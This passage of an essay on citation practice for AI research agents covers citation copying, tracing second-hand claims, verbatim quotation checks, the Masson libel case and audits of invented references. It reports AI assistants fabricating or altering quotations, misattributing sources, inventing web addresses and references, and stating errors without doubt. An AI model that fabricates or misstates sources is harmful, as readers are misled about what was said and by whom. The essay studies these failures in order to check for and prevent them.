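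Copying of this kind leaves traces. In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used misprints to estimate how many people consult the papers they cite. They took a celebrated physics paper with about 4,300 citations and found 196 that contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most popular one had appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to get the same digit of a page number wrong in the same way, so the repeats must come from copying someone else's reference. If D is the number of distinct misprints and T is the total, T − D citers certainly copied. Giving the other D the benefit of the doubt, the share R who went to the original is at most about

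R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

Some of those 45 presumably made their slip while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model to allow for it. In the model, each new citer finds the reference in an earlier paper. With probability R the citer reads the original, and otherwise copies the reference, misprints included. Either way there is a small chance of a new misprint. With N for the total number of citations, this gives

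R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22.

A version that doesn't assume a steady state gives 0.17, so they estimate that only about 20% of citers read the original.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Misprints reveal who copied a reference, but a person can read a paper and still copy its details from another list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that this is rare, and they generously count anyone who consulted the original or a trusted database as a reader. Their follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, covers twelve papers and claims, more cautiously, that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists. An agent's log lists the pages it fetched, so there is less need to infer. If a cited work isn't in the log, the agent did not open it on that run.

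What should a writer cite after reading a page that credits its claim to something else? The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016) works through an example that O. B. Rekdal had used in an article on academic urban legends. In 1995 K. Sune Larsson wrote that people wrongly thought spinach was rich in iron because of a misplaced decimal point, and cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin. A writer who has read only Larsson has several options:

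- Giving no source at all leaves readers with nothing to check.
- Citing Larsson alone is truthful about what the writer read, but makes him look like the origin of the claim.
- "Hamblin, 1981, cited in Larsson, 1995" is fully honest, and it is the right form when the original is out of reach. Hamblin's article is easy to find online, so here it would be lazy.
- Citing Hamblin alone, unread, is what the essay calls an "academic lie".
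- The writer can open Hamblin's article.

Anyone who takes the last option finds that Hamblin offered no evidence for the decimal error, so the myth-busting story was itself undocumented, and that Larsson had misreported him in several respects. Adding citations would not have helped, because the later books and articles that tell the story lead back to the same sentence in Hamblin. Mielewczik and Moll (2019), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, treat the decimal error as the best known of several competing explanations for the belief.

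Even a published correction can spread the error. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked at 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 took a negative stance. A keyword search is prone to the same mistake, because a paper attacking a claim contains the same words as the claim.

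People pass on quotations in the same way. Writers on medicine long credited William H. Stewart, a former U.S. Surgeon General, with announcing that infectious disease had been conquered. According to *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, the attribution began with second-hand spoken accounts of a speech for which nobody could find a transcript. It then appeared in print with an incorrect citation, which later authors could copy.

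### What AI search tools credit

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

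The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

Some of the answers cited republished copies. For three of ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions on other sites, although Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. Its free version cited an unofficial copy for one excerpt. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of the newspaper's article. A licensed copy normally has the same words, so the main harm is that the wrong organization gets the credit. Readers can't be sure that an unofficial copy has the same words.

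These error rates are probably out of date, because the products have changed a lot since they were measured. The researchers also ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt. Later tests use different questions, so they can't show exactly how much the products have improved.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined 2,709 answers by AI assistants to questions about the news. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that sourcing was the biggest weakness. A companion toolkit from the project lists wrong attribution of secondary or syndicated content as a separate type of failure.

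In the most recent test, a Canadian study, Bridgman and Owen (2026, *AI News Audit*) asked the cheaper models of four companies questions on 140 news articles from February 2026, with web search on. Of the answers to general questions, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. A link counted whether or not that site had done the original reporting. When the question named the outlet and also asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that poor attribution is a design choice. Their conclusion has some merit, but when the question names the outlet, the model only has to repeat it.

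They also found that the models covered the substance of paywalled articles nearly as often as that of free ones (64% against 70%). They think this is mostly because the models found the same story free elsewhere. So the page an agent reads will often be someone else's version of a report it can't open, and nothing on that page requires it to look further.

The page between a claim and its first source may also be written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged about 16% of the pages cited in the answers. That figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But a model often writes such a page from other pages, and it may not name them.

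In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated a web where this has become normal. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages from Google and had a small model blend them into 20 new articles like those a content farm might publish. With all 20 added, AI-written pages made up two-thirds of the pool but about 80% of the top ten results, and they received 82% to 87% of the citations. Answer accuracy stayed close to 70% throughout.

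So a developer who measured only accuracy would have noticed nothing. But because of how they were made, all the new articles were second-hand, and an answer with five citations might rest on a single original page. Real content farms may reach the top of the results more or less often than these articles did.

### What to record

Software should start the record when the agent opens a page. It should save the relevant passage as a snippet, along with its location (the web address plus a page, heading or paragraph), the time of retrieval, and an archived copy of the page as the agent received it. The model should not type any of this, for the same reasons that pointers are safer than retyped quotations.

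The archived copy matters because a second visit may not return the same page. Hirsch and colleagues took source documents from the systems' own logs instead of downloading them again, since paywalls, changing content and differences between crawlers would have confounded the results. Chaganti stored the whole source collection with a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash changes if anyone alters the text. The archive doesn't have to be public. Chaganti releases a list of the papers and a script that rebuilds the collection, but not the articles.

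Each entry then needs a mark showing whether the document is first-hand or second-hand for that particular claim. A research paper is first-hand for its own measurements and usually second-hand for the background in its introduction, where most of the lichen papers put the 8% figure. A press release is first-hand for what a company announced, but it may be poor evidence that the announcement is true. Phrases like "according to", citations, agency credits, and numbers with no explanation of how they were obtained all suggest that a page is second-hand for the claim.

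For a second-hand claim, the agent opens the source cited on the page and repeats the process, comparing the wording at each step. It stops when it reaches the document that first made the claim, or when it can't trace the claim any further, as happened with Hamblin. If it has found no evidence by then, it should drop the claim or tell readers that it found none. If the original exists but the agent can't read it, the agent should say so and name the page it did read, using either the "cited in" form or plain words such as "as Reuters reported". Pages that lead back to the same origin count as one source.

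Doing this for every sentence would be slow and expensive. The Norwegian essay accepts that people have limited time to pursue originals, and an agent has a budget too. An agent should start with numbers, quotations, surprising claims and anything the conclusion depends on. The evidence for the procedure is uneven. Hirsch and colleagues' experiment gives some support to working from snippets, but the case for following claims back relies on histories like those of the lichens and the spinach. These show what happens when nobody traces a claim, but not how often an agent would succeed in tracing one.

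### An invented example

In this made-up example, a bus operator called Marlow Vale Buses issues a press release about a tyre trial on 3 March. A news agency, Northern Wire, runs a short story on it the same day, and a blog called Greener Fleets picks up the wire story on 9 March. On 20 May a research agent finds the blog and writes in its notes: "Low-friction tyres cut fuel use by 6% (Greener Fleets)."

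The note fairly reflects the blog, except that it omits the blog's mention of buses. It might well pass a local test like Hirsch and colleagues'. The agent marks the blog as second-hand and traces the claim back, which produces this record. Software saves a copy of each page as it arrives.

| Retrieved on 20 May | Location | Snippet | Status for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Greener Fleets, paragraph 3 | "A study has found that low-friction tyres cut bus fuel use by 6%." | Second-hand; links to Northern Wire |
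| 14:04 | Northern Wire, paragraph 1 | "New low-friction tyres cut fuel use by 6%, Marlow Vale Buses says." | Second-hand; mentions a press release |
| 14:07 | Marlow Vale Buses press release, paragraph 2 | "Low-friction tyres cut fuel use by up to 6% in a trial on 12 of our buses." | First-hand for what the operator announced; no trial report found |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows how the claim changed. The wire story dropped "up to" and the number of buses. The blog called the company's announcement a study. The agent replaces its note with this one, which the record marks as generated text based on the 14:07 snippet: "Marlow Vale Buses says that low-friction tyres cut fuel use by up to 6% in a trial on 12 of its buses. No published results found."

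The finished report can use that sentence and cite the press release. It should not cite the blog and the wire story as further support, because the press release was their only source.

If the operator had instead taken the release down before May, the agent would have had to write that, according to a Northern Wire story about a press release the agent could not read, Marlow Vale Buses said the tyres cut fuel use by 6%. That sentence would describe its source accurately but still omit the words "up to" before the figure.

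## What may stand between quotation marks

A research agent should put words in quotation marks only if those exact words appear in source text that it has stored. A program can enforce this rule by comparing each quotation with the stored text character by character. The model's own notes, a search service's generated answer and whatever the model retained from training are not source text, even when they are accurate. An agent that has only these can paraphrase the remark or leave it out.

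Editors often put the rule more loosely. In his note on the withdrawn Ars Technica article, which 404 Media quoted, Ken Fisher wrote that direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said", but a fair paraphrase does that too. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC set a stricter standard in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). A quotation should have the speaker's exact words in the same order, credit the right person, and be recognizable as a quotation. An assistant breaks the last condition if it copies words without quotation marks. An evaluator at the American broadcaster NPR caught Perplexity doing this and noted that it can count as plagiarism.

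### What newspapers and courts allow

The New York Times's guidelines on integrity forbid its journalists to clean up quotations. They may leave out an "um" and, with judgment, a false start. For any longer cut, they must close the quotation, attribute the words again and open a new one. The Times does adjust spelling, punctuation and capitalization to its own style. The Associated Press does not let its reporters change a quotation, even to correct grammar, and has them paraphrase a flawed remark instead.

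American libel law is more forgiving. *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* concerned Janet Malcolm's profile of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Malcolm had taped more than 40 hours of interviews, but none of the six disputed passages appeared on the tapes in the form she printed. She said that she had not recorded some conversations and had typed up her notes of them. As a public figure, Masson had to prove that she had published a defamatory falsehood knowingly or recklessly, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when an altered quotation is false.

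Masson argued that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax should count as a knowing falsehood. The Court thought this too strict, since interviewers who work from notes have to reconstruct sentences, and even those with a recording have to edit rambling speech. The appeals court had protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. The Court rejected that as well, because journalists could then present their own interpretations as other people's words, and readers would have no way to tell. It held that a deliberate alteration is a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning of the statement.

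Under this test, the Court ruled that five of the six passages could count as false. Four of the six show how it reasoned:

| Printed as Masson's words | On the tape | Material change? |
|---|---|---|
| He took an old family name as his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| Of an attack on psychoanalysis that ended a lecture: "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because he believed it | A jury could find one |
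| Two eminent colleagues treated him like an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | A jury could find one |
| He would have made the Freud house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He praised Freud's library, and spoke elsewhere of great parties at the house | A closer question, but a jury could find one |

*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* was the Supreme Court's first ruling on the legal risks of fabricating quotations. Denniston (1991), in *Masson Ruling Sets Up Jury As Editor*, described enormous relief among journalists and plainly thought they were making too much of the ruling. Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

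Libel law compensates people for damage to their reputations, so it does not cover a misquotation that leaves the speaker's reputation intact, even one that misleads every reader about what the speaker said.

### Why an agent needs a stricter rule

Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, argued in a partial dissent that a writer who knowingly attributes to someone words they did not say has published a known falsehood, and that no test of meaning is needed. Under the majority's test, he complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." Writers don't need to reconstruct anything if they have a tape, and if they can't remember the exact words, they can report the remark without quotation marks.

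White's argument did not persuade the majority, and it may be too harsh a rule for reporters, but it fits an agent well. An agent quoting a stored document is always in the position of the writer with the tape, so the majority's sympathy for people working from hurried notes doesn't apply.

The test of meaning is also hard to apply. The lower courts found no question for a jury in any of the six passages, and the Supreme Court agreed with them about only one. An agent that tidied its quotations would have to judge whether each change altered the meaning, probably using the same model that made the change. A reporter has at least heard the speaker and can call back to ask. A program can't judge meaning reliably, but it can check whether two strings of characters are identical.

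The strict rule is a small burden, because an agent can nearly always paraphrase instead. The rule will sometimes exclude a good-faith quotation because of a misprint or a badly converted file, which is inconvenient but doesn't harm readers.

### Cuts, insertions and second-hand words

An ellipsis shows readers that the writer has cut something, though not what. In one of Malcolm's passages, a cut changed what Masson seemed to mean. On the tape, Masson describes how Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, urged him to keep quiet about his dismissal. Eissler told him that silence was the honorable thing, that it would save face, and that the archives might take him back in a few years. "Well, he had the wrong man," Masson concluded. The printed version kept the appeal to honor but dropped the other inducements without marking the cut. Masson therefore seemed to be refusing to act honorably,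 when on the tape he was refusing something closer to a deal. An ellipsis would have shown the cut but not corrected the false impression.

The Times's method of closing one quotation and opening another suits an agent better than an ellipsis, because software can look up each piece separately. But a quotation split this way can still mislead, and so can one with no words cut from its middle. For example, "the drug causes harm" is an exact quotation from the invented sentence "There is no evidence that the drug causes harm." The agent should therefore store the sentences around every quotation and compare them with the quoted words, checking especially for lost negatives, conditions and hedges.

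Square brackets mark words the writer has added. They are fairly safe when they only identify someone, as when the Court turned Masson's "caught dead with me" into "caught dead with [him]". They are risky when they replace a verb or a number, because the reader can't see the original. An agent should use them only for names, pronouns and capital letters.

The Court also cleaned up Masson's speech. When Malcolm asked about the attack on psychoanalysis in his lecture, he answered, "That it was, was true." The opinion later quotes this as "[because] it was true", which marks the added word but not the stumble it removed. A strict check would fail this quotation even though no reasonable reader would object to it, and an agent should accept that result and quote a different passage. A moment later on the same tape, Masson says "I really believe it", which can be quoted unchanged.

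As Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* points out, AI transcription and translation services use the same technology as chatbots. A machine transcript is therefore generated text, and finding a quotation in it doesn't prove that the speaker said those words. Someone has to listen to that part of the recording. Until then the agent should paraphrase, or tell readers that the words come from an automatic transcript. A parliament's official record is safer, but its editors may have tidied the speech, so the agent should name the record as its source.

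The words of a translated quotation do not appear in the source, so the agent should store the original passage, run its check on that, and label the translation. Tobitt, for example, notes that Google translated the Danish editor's remarks about the Berlingske case. The label matters because a translation has no single correct wording. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, the French phrase "coucou nazi", from a satirical radio segment, appears in English as "Nazi hello" on one page and "Nazi salute" on the next.

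A quotation found only inside someone else's article is second-hand, so the agent should trace it as it would any second-hand claim, or name the article as well as the speaker. It should also quote only the words that the article itself has in quotation marks. ChatGPT seems to have slipped here with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, whom it quoted as denouncing a "stupid trade war". According to the evaluator at Radio-Canada, Canada's French-language public broadcaster, Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with marks around the one word. (The broadcasters translated their evaluators' comments into English where necessary, so even the corrected version may not be Trudeau's exact wording.)

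### How often AI assistants get quotations wrong

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Each broadcaster worked in its own language (14 in all) and asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Its journalists then rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on several criteria, and answered a separate question about direct quotations.

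Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. The share was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies roughly one in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. These are shares of answers, so an answer with one bad quotation counts the same as an answer with five.

Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham had three bad quotations. It apparently invented one from the union and one from the city council, and it reworded a real one from Sharon Graham, the union's leader. Graham had said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts"; in Perplexity's version they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The rewording keeps the gist, so it might well pass the test in *Masson*, but it makes Graham sound more formal than she was.

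Other changes were more serious. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying they "remain unmet", which is a different claim. ChatGPT quoted Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, accurately but attributed her words to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right speaker.

Sourcing was worse than quotation, with 31% of all answers having a significant sourcing problem, such as a missing source, a source that did not contain the claim, or a credit that nobody could verify. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. One Gemini answer credited a Radio France segment but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

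The study grew out of an earlier one by the BBC alone, published in February 2025, in which 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. DW reports that almost a fifth of the answers citing the BBC in that earlier study introduced factual errors. The 13% is a share of quotations and the later study's 12% is a share of answers, so they don't show a trend. Overall quality can be compared more fairly using only the BBC's own ratings, in which the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first study and free versions in the second, so the products may have improved by more than these figures suggest.

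Advanced Television's *Study* reported that the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. The 2025 figures are now old for this field, as they date from when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o.

In their test of clinical answers, Zhang and colleagues gave 14 newer models an easier task. The models received the relevant guideline sections with each of 222 questions, and a quotation passed if it appeared in the section cited for it. For 11 of the models, 94.5% to 100% of quotations passed, with claude-opus-5 and gemini-3.8-flash at 100%. For the other three, all small models, only 66%, 69% and 79% passed. Some of the failures may be real guideline sentences that the model credited to the wrong section.

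A good model with the text in front of it usually copies correctly. For example, gpt-5.4 passed 97.4% of the time. At that rate, though, a report with 40 quotations would contain about one bad one, and nobody could find it by looking for a sentence that seems wrong.

### The verbatim check, step by step

A program can find it quickly. Steps 2 to 4 below follow Zhang and colleagues' method, and the other steps adapt it to a finished report.

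1. Collect every passage in quotation marks from the draft, with the source and speaker given for it.
2. Normalise the quotation and the stored source text in the same way. This means using one standard encoding for each character, ignoring capitals, treating curly and straight quotation marks as the same, doing likewise for the various dashes, reducing every run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and removing footnote markers and list bullets.
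3. Search the source for the normalised quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If the quotation has an ellipsis, split it there and require every piece to appear in the source in the same order.
5. If the quotation has square brackets, set aside the bracketed words and check what remains in the same way.
6. When the search succeeds, replace the draft's wording with the original characters from the source, apart from marked changes. When it fails, return the quotation to the model with the stored passage, or drop it.

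Only 45% of claude-haiku-4.5's quotations matched exactly, and another 24% matched after normalising. But normalising should never remove a word, a minus sign or a quotation mark. If it deleted quotation marks, a report that Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war would seem to contain the whole phrase that ChatGPT attributed to him. Footnote markers also need care, because a raised 2 may be part of a formula.

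The software uses the normalised text only to find the passage. In the sixth step, it prints the passage exactly as it appears in the source, so the reader never sees the normalised version. Deleting the quotation marks would not fix a failed quotation, just as it would not have fixed Vandermeersch's.

Zhang and colleagues' rule for ellipses is a little too lenient for published text. Their program ignores quoted pieces shorter than ten characters, so a model could put "is not" between two ellipses and the program would not check it. The pieces can also come from anywhere in a section, which may run to several pages. A stricter version would check every piece and require them all to come from the same paragraph.

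The check also depends on the stored text being accurate. In one machine-readable copy of the *Masson* opinion, the case name Gertz appears as "Genz" in one place and "Geriz" in another. A correct quotation of either passage would fail a check against that copy, while one that repeated the error would pass. Somebody should check important quotations from scanned documents against the page image.

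### Why a similarity score is not enough

Developers sometimes use a similarity score instead, hoping to forgive small differences. A common one is

similarity = 2M / T,

where M is the number of characters that match in order and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

The opening of the First Amendment, "Congress shall make no law respecting an establishment of religion", has 66 characters. Deleting "no" and the space after it reverses the meaning but leaves 63 characters, all of which match the original. The similarity score is 2 × 63 / (66 + 63) = 126/129, or about 0.98.

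The correct 66-character quotation scores only 2 × 66 / 1,066, or about 0.12, against a stored 1,000-character passage that contains it, because the formula lowers the score when the lengths differ. A program that accepted anything above 0.9 would therefore reject the correct quotation when comparing it with the whole passage, but approve the false one when comparing it with a single sentence.

The length problem can be solved by comparing the quotation with each stretch of similar length in the passage and keeping the best score. But the score measures only how much text changed, so the quotation missing "no" still gets 0.98, even though dropping that word can reverse the meaning. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because one harmless typographical difference in the same sentence also scores 0.98 (2 × 65 / 132). Longer quotations score even higher, with more than 0.997 when "no" and a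 space are dropped from 600 characters.

An exact search for the altered sentence fails, as it should. But if the writer marks the gap with an ellipsis, "Congress shall make … law respecting an establishment of religion" passes, because both pieces appear in the source in the right order. Software should therefore display the omitted words and hold the quotation back if they include "no", "not", "unless", "only" or similar words. Such a list will miss many bad cuts, so a person or a judge model should also read the omitted words. A similarity score can still help find the passage that a failed quotation probably came from.

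### Letting software copy the words

Alternatively, the model only points to a stored passage and software copies the words, as in Anthropic's Citations feature. Zhang and colleagues mention LongCite, a project that trained models to cite numbered sentences in this way. Anthropic's feature also returns the passage's start and end positions for plain text and page numbers for PDFs. Developers who want larger or smaller units can divide the text themselves.

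Copying a quotation by pointer prevents rewording, whereas a check can only catch it afterwards. But whole sentences are often too long for running prose, and an agent quoting only four words has to specify where they begin and end. Copying by pointer also carries any errors in the stored text into the quotation.

Anthropic's feature attaches the copied passage to the model's answer as a separate item, but the model still writes the answer itself. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover words that the model puts in quotation marks in its own sentences. A system that uses pointers should either have software insert the copied words into the sentence or run the verbatim check on the finished text as well.

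### Ban extraction, or check it?

Ars Technica's revised rule bars its journalists from using AI to extract material that they then attribute to a source, so a reporter has to take the source's words directly from the post, transcript or recording.

The ban has advantages for a newsroom. A reporter who reads the source sees the sentences around a quotation, and so may notice a cut like the one in Masson's story about Eissler. The verbatim check would miss that cut if the gap was marked. The ban also doesn't depend on a tired person remembering to run a program.

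It is hard to enforce, though, because a quotation that AI extracted correctly looks the same as one a reporter copied by hand. An automatic check leaves a log, and an editor can refuse to publish any quotation without an entry. People also misquote without AI, and Malcolm had her tapes and no tight deadline. Checking every quotation, whether a person or AI selected it, would cover those errors too. It would very probably have stopped the Ars Technica quotations, since the original post was available to search.

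A research agent can't follow the ban on extraction unless it stops attributing anything to anyone, because no reporter reads the sources for it. The workable policy for an agent is to allow extraction, have software copy or check every quotation, and block any that fail the check. A newsroom could reasonably also require the reporter to open the source and read the surrounding passage.

Ars Technica's ban on using AI to extract attributed material also covers paraphrases. For a reporter who has time to read the source, the ban is easier to defend for paraphrases than for quotations, because an exact-match search can't detect when an AI tool has misstated someone's view in its own words.

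## Checking that a cited work exists

A verbatim check works only on sources the agent has stored. Most citations don't include a quotation, though, and a model can write a citation without opening any source. An agent therefore has to check separately that each work it cites exists.

A reference may lead nowhere because the work never existed, because the reference gives the wrong authors, year or identifier for a real work, or because the page it links to has gone offline. An agent should delete an invented reference, along with any claim that has no other source. It should use the publisher's record to correct wrong details, and replace a dead link with a link to an archived copy.

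In *Testing Our Foundations*, a conference paper due out in February, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found the first two problems in the reference list of one 2025 paper on computing education. One entry, "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", seems never to have been published. Another, "Conversing with Copilot", is a real paper, but it dates from 2023, not 2024, and its three authors are not the people listed. A reader who searched for that title would find the paper and probably not check the other details.

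### Telling invented addresses from dead ones

When a program requests a web address, the server replies with a status code, such as 200 for a page that exists or 404 for one it can't find. A 404 doesn't reveal whether the page ever existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, settled this with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. If an address failed but the archive had a copy from any date, they classed it as stale. If the archive had no copy, they classed it as invented. So

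invented = non-resolving − stale,

where "non-resolving" covers addresses that return an error or no reply. They left out the 403 code, which usually means that a site blocks automated visitors.

They applied this test to about 23,000 addresses that ten AI systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were invented, and 5.4% to 18.5% did not resolve.

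Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which together invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models that ran a single search. Google's agent accounts for the entire gap. It invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Google's agent also cited many more addresses, 113 per report, so each of its reports contained about 15 invented ones on average, compared with one or two for OpenAI's.

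Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of web addresses it has seen, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it visited, but they could not inspect either product's internals. They also call their figures a lower bound, which seems too confident because counting a real page as invented when the archive never saved it pushes the figures up.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker, a short program that labels each address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. The models could use it while answering 435 questions written by experts. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more detailed breakdown still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented, perhaps because it includes some that the model proposed and later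 dropped. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls, slow servers and blocks on automated access. When the researchers tried a sample of those in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses it had flagged, some of them for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work. A developer can avoid this by having software delete flagged addresses instead of asking the model to. Software can also reject any address missing from the run's log of opened pages, which would keep out invented addresses. All of these models are about a year old or older, so current rates may be lower.

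### References written from memory

An agent that finds nothing suitable in its search results may rely on what it learned in training to supply a reference. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* measured how well that works in models released between March 2023 and May 2026, without web search. Each model received passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and had to supply the full reference, with a DOI or a PubMed identifier (an article's number in the medical index PubMed). A program searched four indexes for every title, and a person reviewed the near matches.

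Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a work that none of the indexes contained, and only 14.9% were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 fabricated a work in 35.3% of responses and got every field right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of fully correct responses, 54.6%.

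Wrong details were common even when the paper was real and its identifier worked. The journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the rest. Other responses attached a real title to the wrong identifier. One gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics, so looking up only the title would have missed the error.

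The test may be harder than ordinary use because 50 of its 69 passages were published with an invented reference, and some of the claims in those passages may have no good source.

### How far invented references have spread

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the 26-model test, also led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

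Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of invented references statistically. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Some titles always fail to match because of misprints or gaps in the indexes, but that share was steady until late 2022. They attribute the rise since then to language models. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, based on projecting their August figures to the end of the year.

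In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from the main conferences on language processing, which the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its branches run. They found 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025. More than half of those 275 came from one conference, EMNLP, where 3.7% of papers had one.

| Audit | What counts as invented | Rate |
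|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Identifier doesn't match the reference, and no index has the title | 1 paper in 458 (2025) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in unmatched titles since late 2022 | 0.21% (bioRxiv) to 1.91% (SSRN) of references (August 2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | A person finds no such work, or one with at least two key details wrong | 2.6% of papers (2025) |

The rates differ partly because some are shares of papers and others are shares of references. A paper with 50 references has 50 chances to include a bad one, so the share of papers affected will be much higher than the share of references.

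But the audits disagree even when both count papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by at least two percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every collection. Topaz and colleagues' figure for 2025 is one in 458, although both teams used PubMed Central. Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two methods in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Topaz's team verified only references that had a DOI or PubMed identifier, so they missed any invented reference that had neither. Zhao's team looked up titles whether or not the reference had an identifier, but they would also have attributed to AI any other change that made titles harder to match after 2022.

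The *Lancet* figure is therefore probably too low, and Zhao's could be too high. But Zhao's method also misses some invented references, because it accepts a work as real if several papers cite the same title.

Sakai and colleagues' rate is high partly because of the field. Zhao's team also found more invented references in computer science than in most subjects, and more in papers whose wording suggests heavy use of AI. But Sakai's team examined only references that mentioned an ACL venue or arXiv, so they will have missed some invented ones.

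All three audits found a steep rise in invented references, and reviewers have done little to stop it. Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references among many real ones, which makes them hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

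### Courts and governments

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions in which someone relied on material an AI tool made up. On 10 October 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor that analysed it.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin labels fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities separately. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lists ten fabricated decisions, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *LaRoche v. Sterett*, a Vermont case from November 2025, is listed only for a false quotation, so checking that the cited decision existed would not have caught the error.

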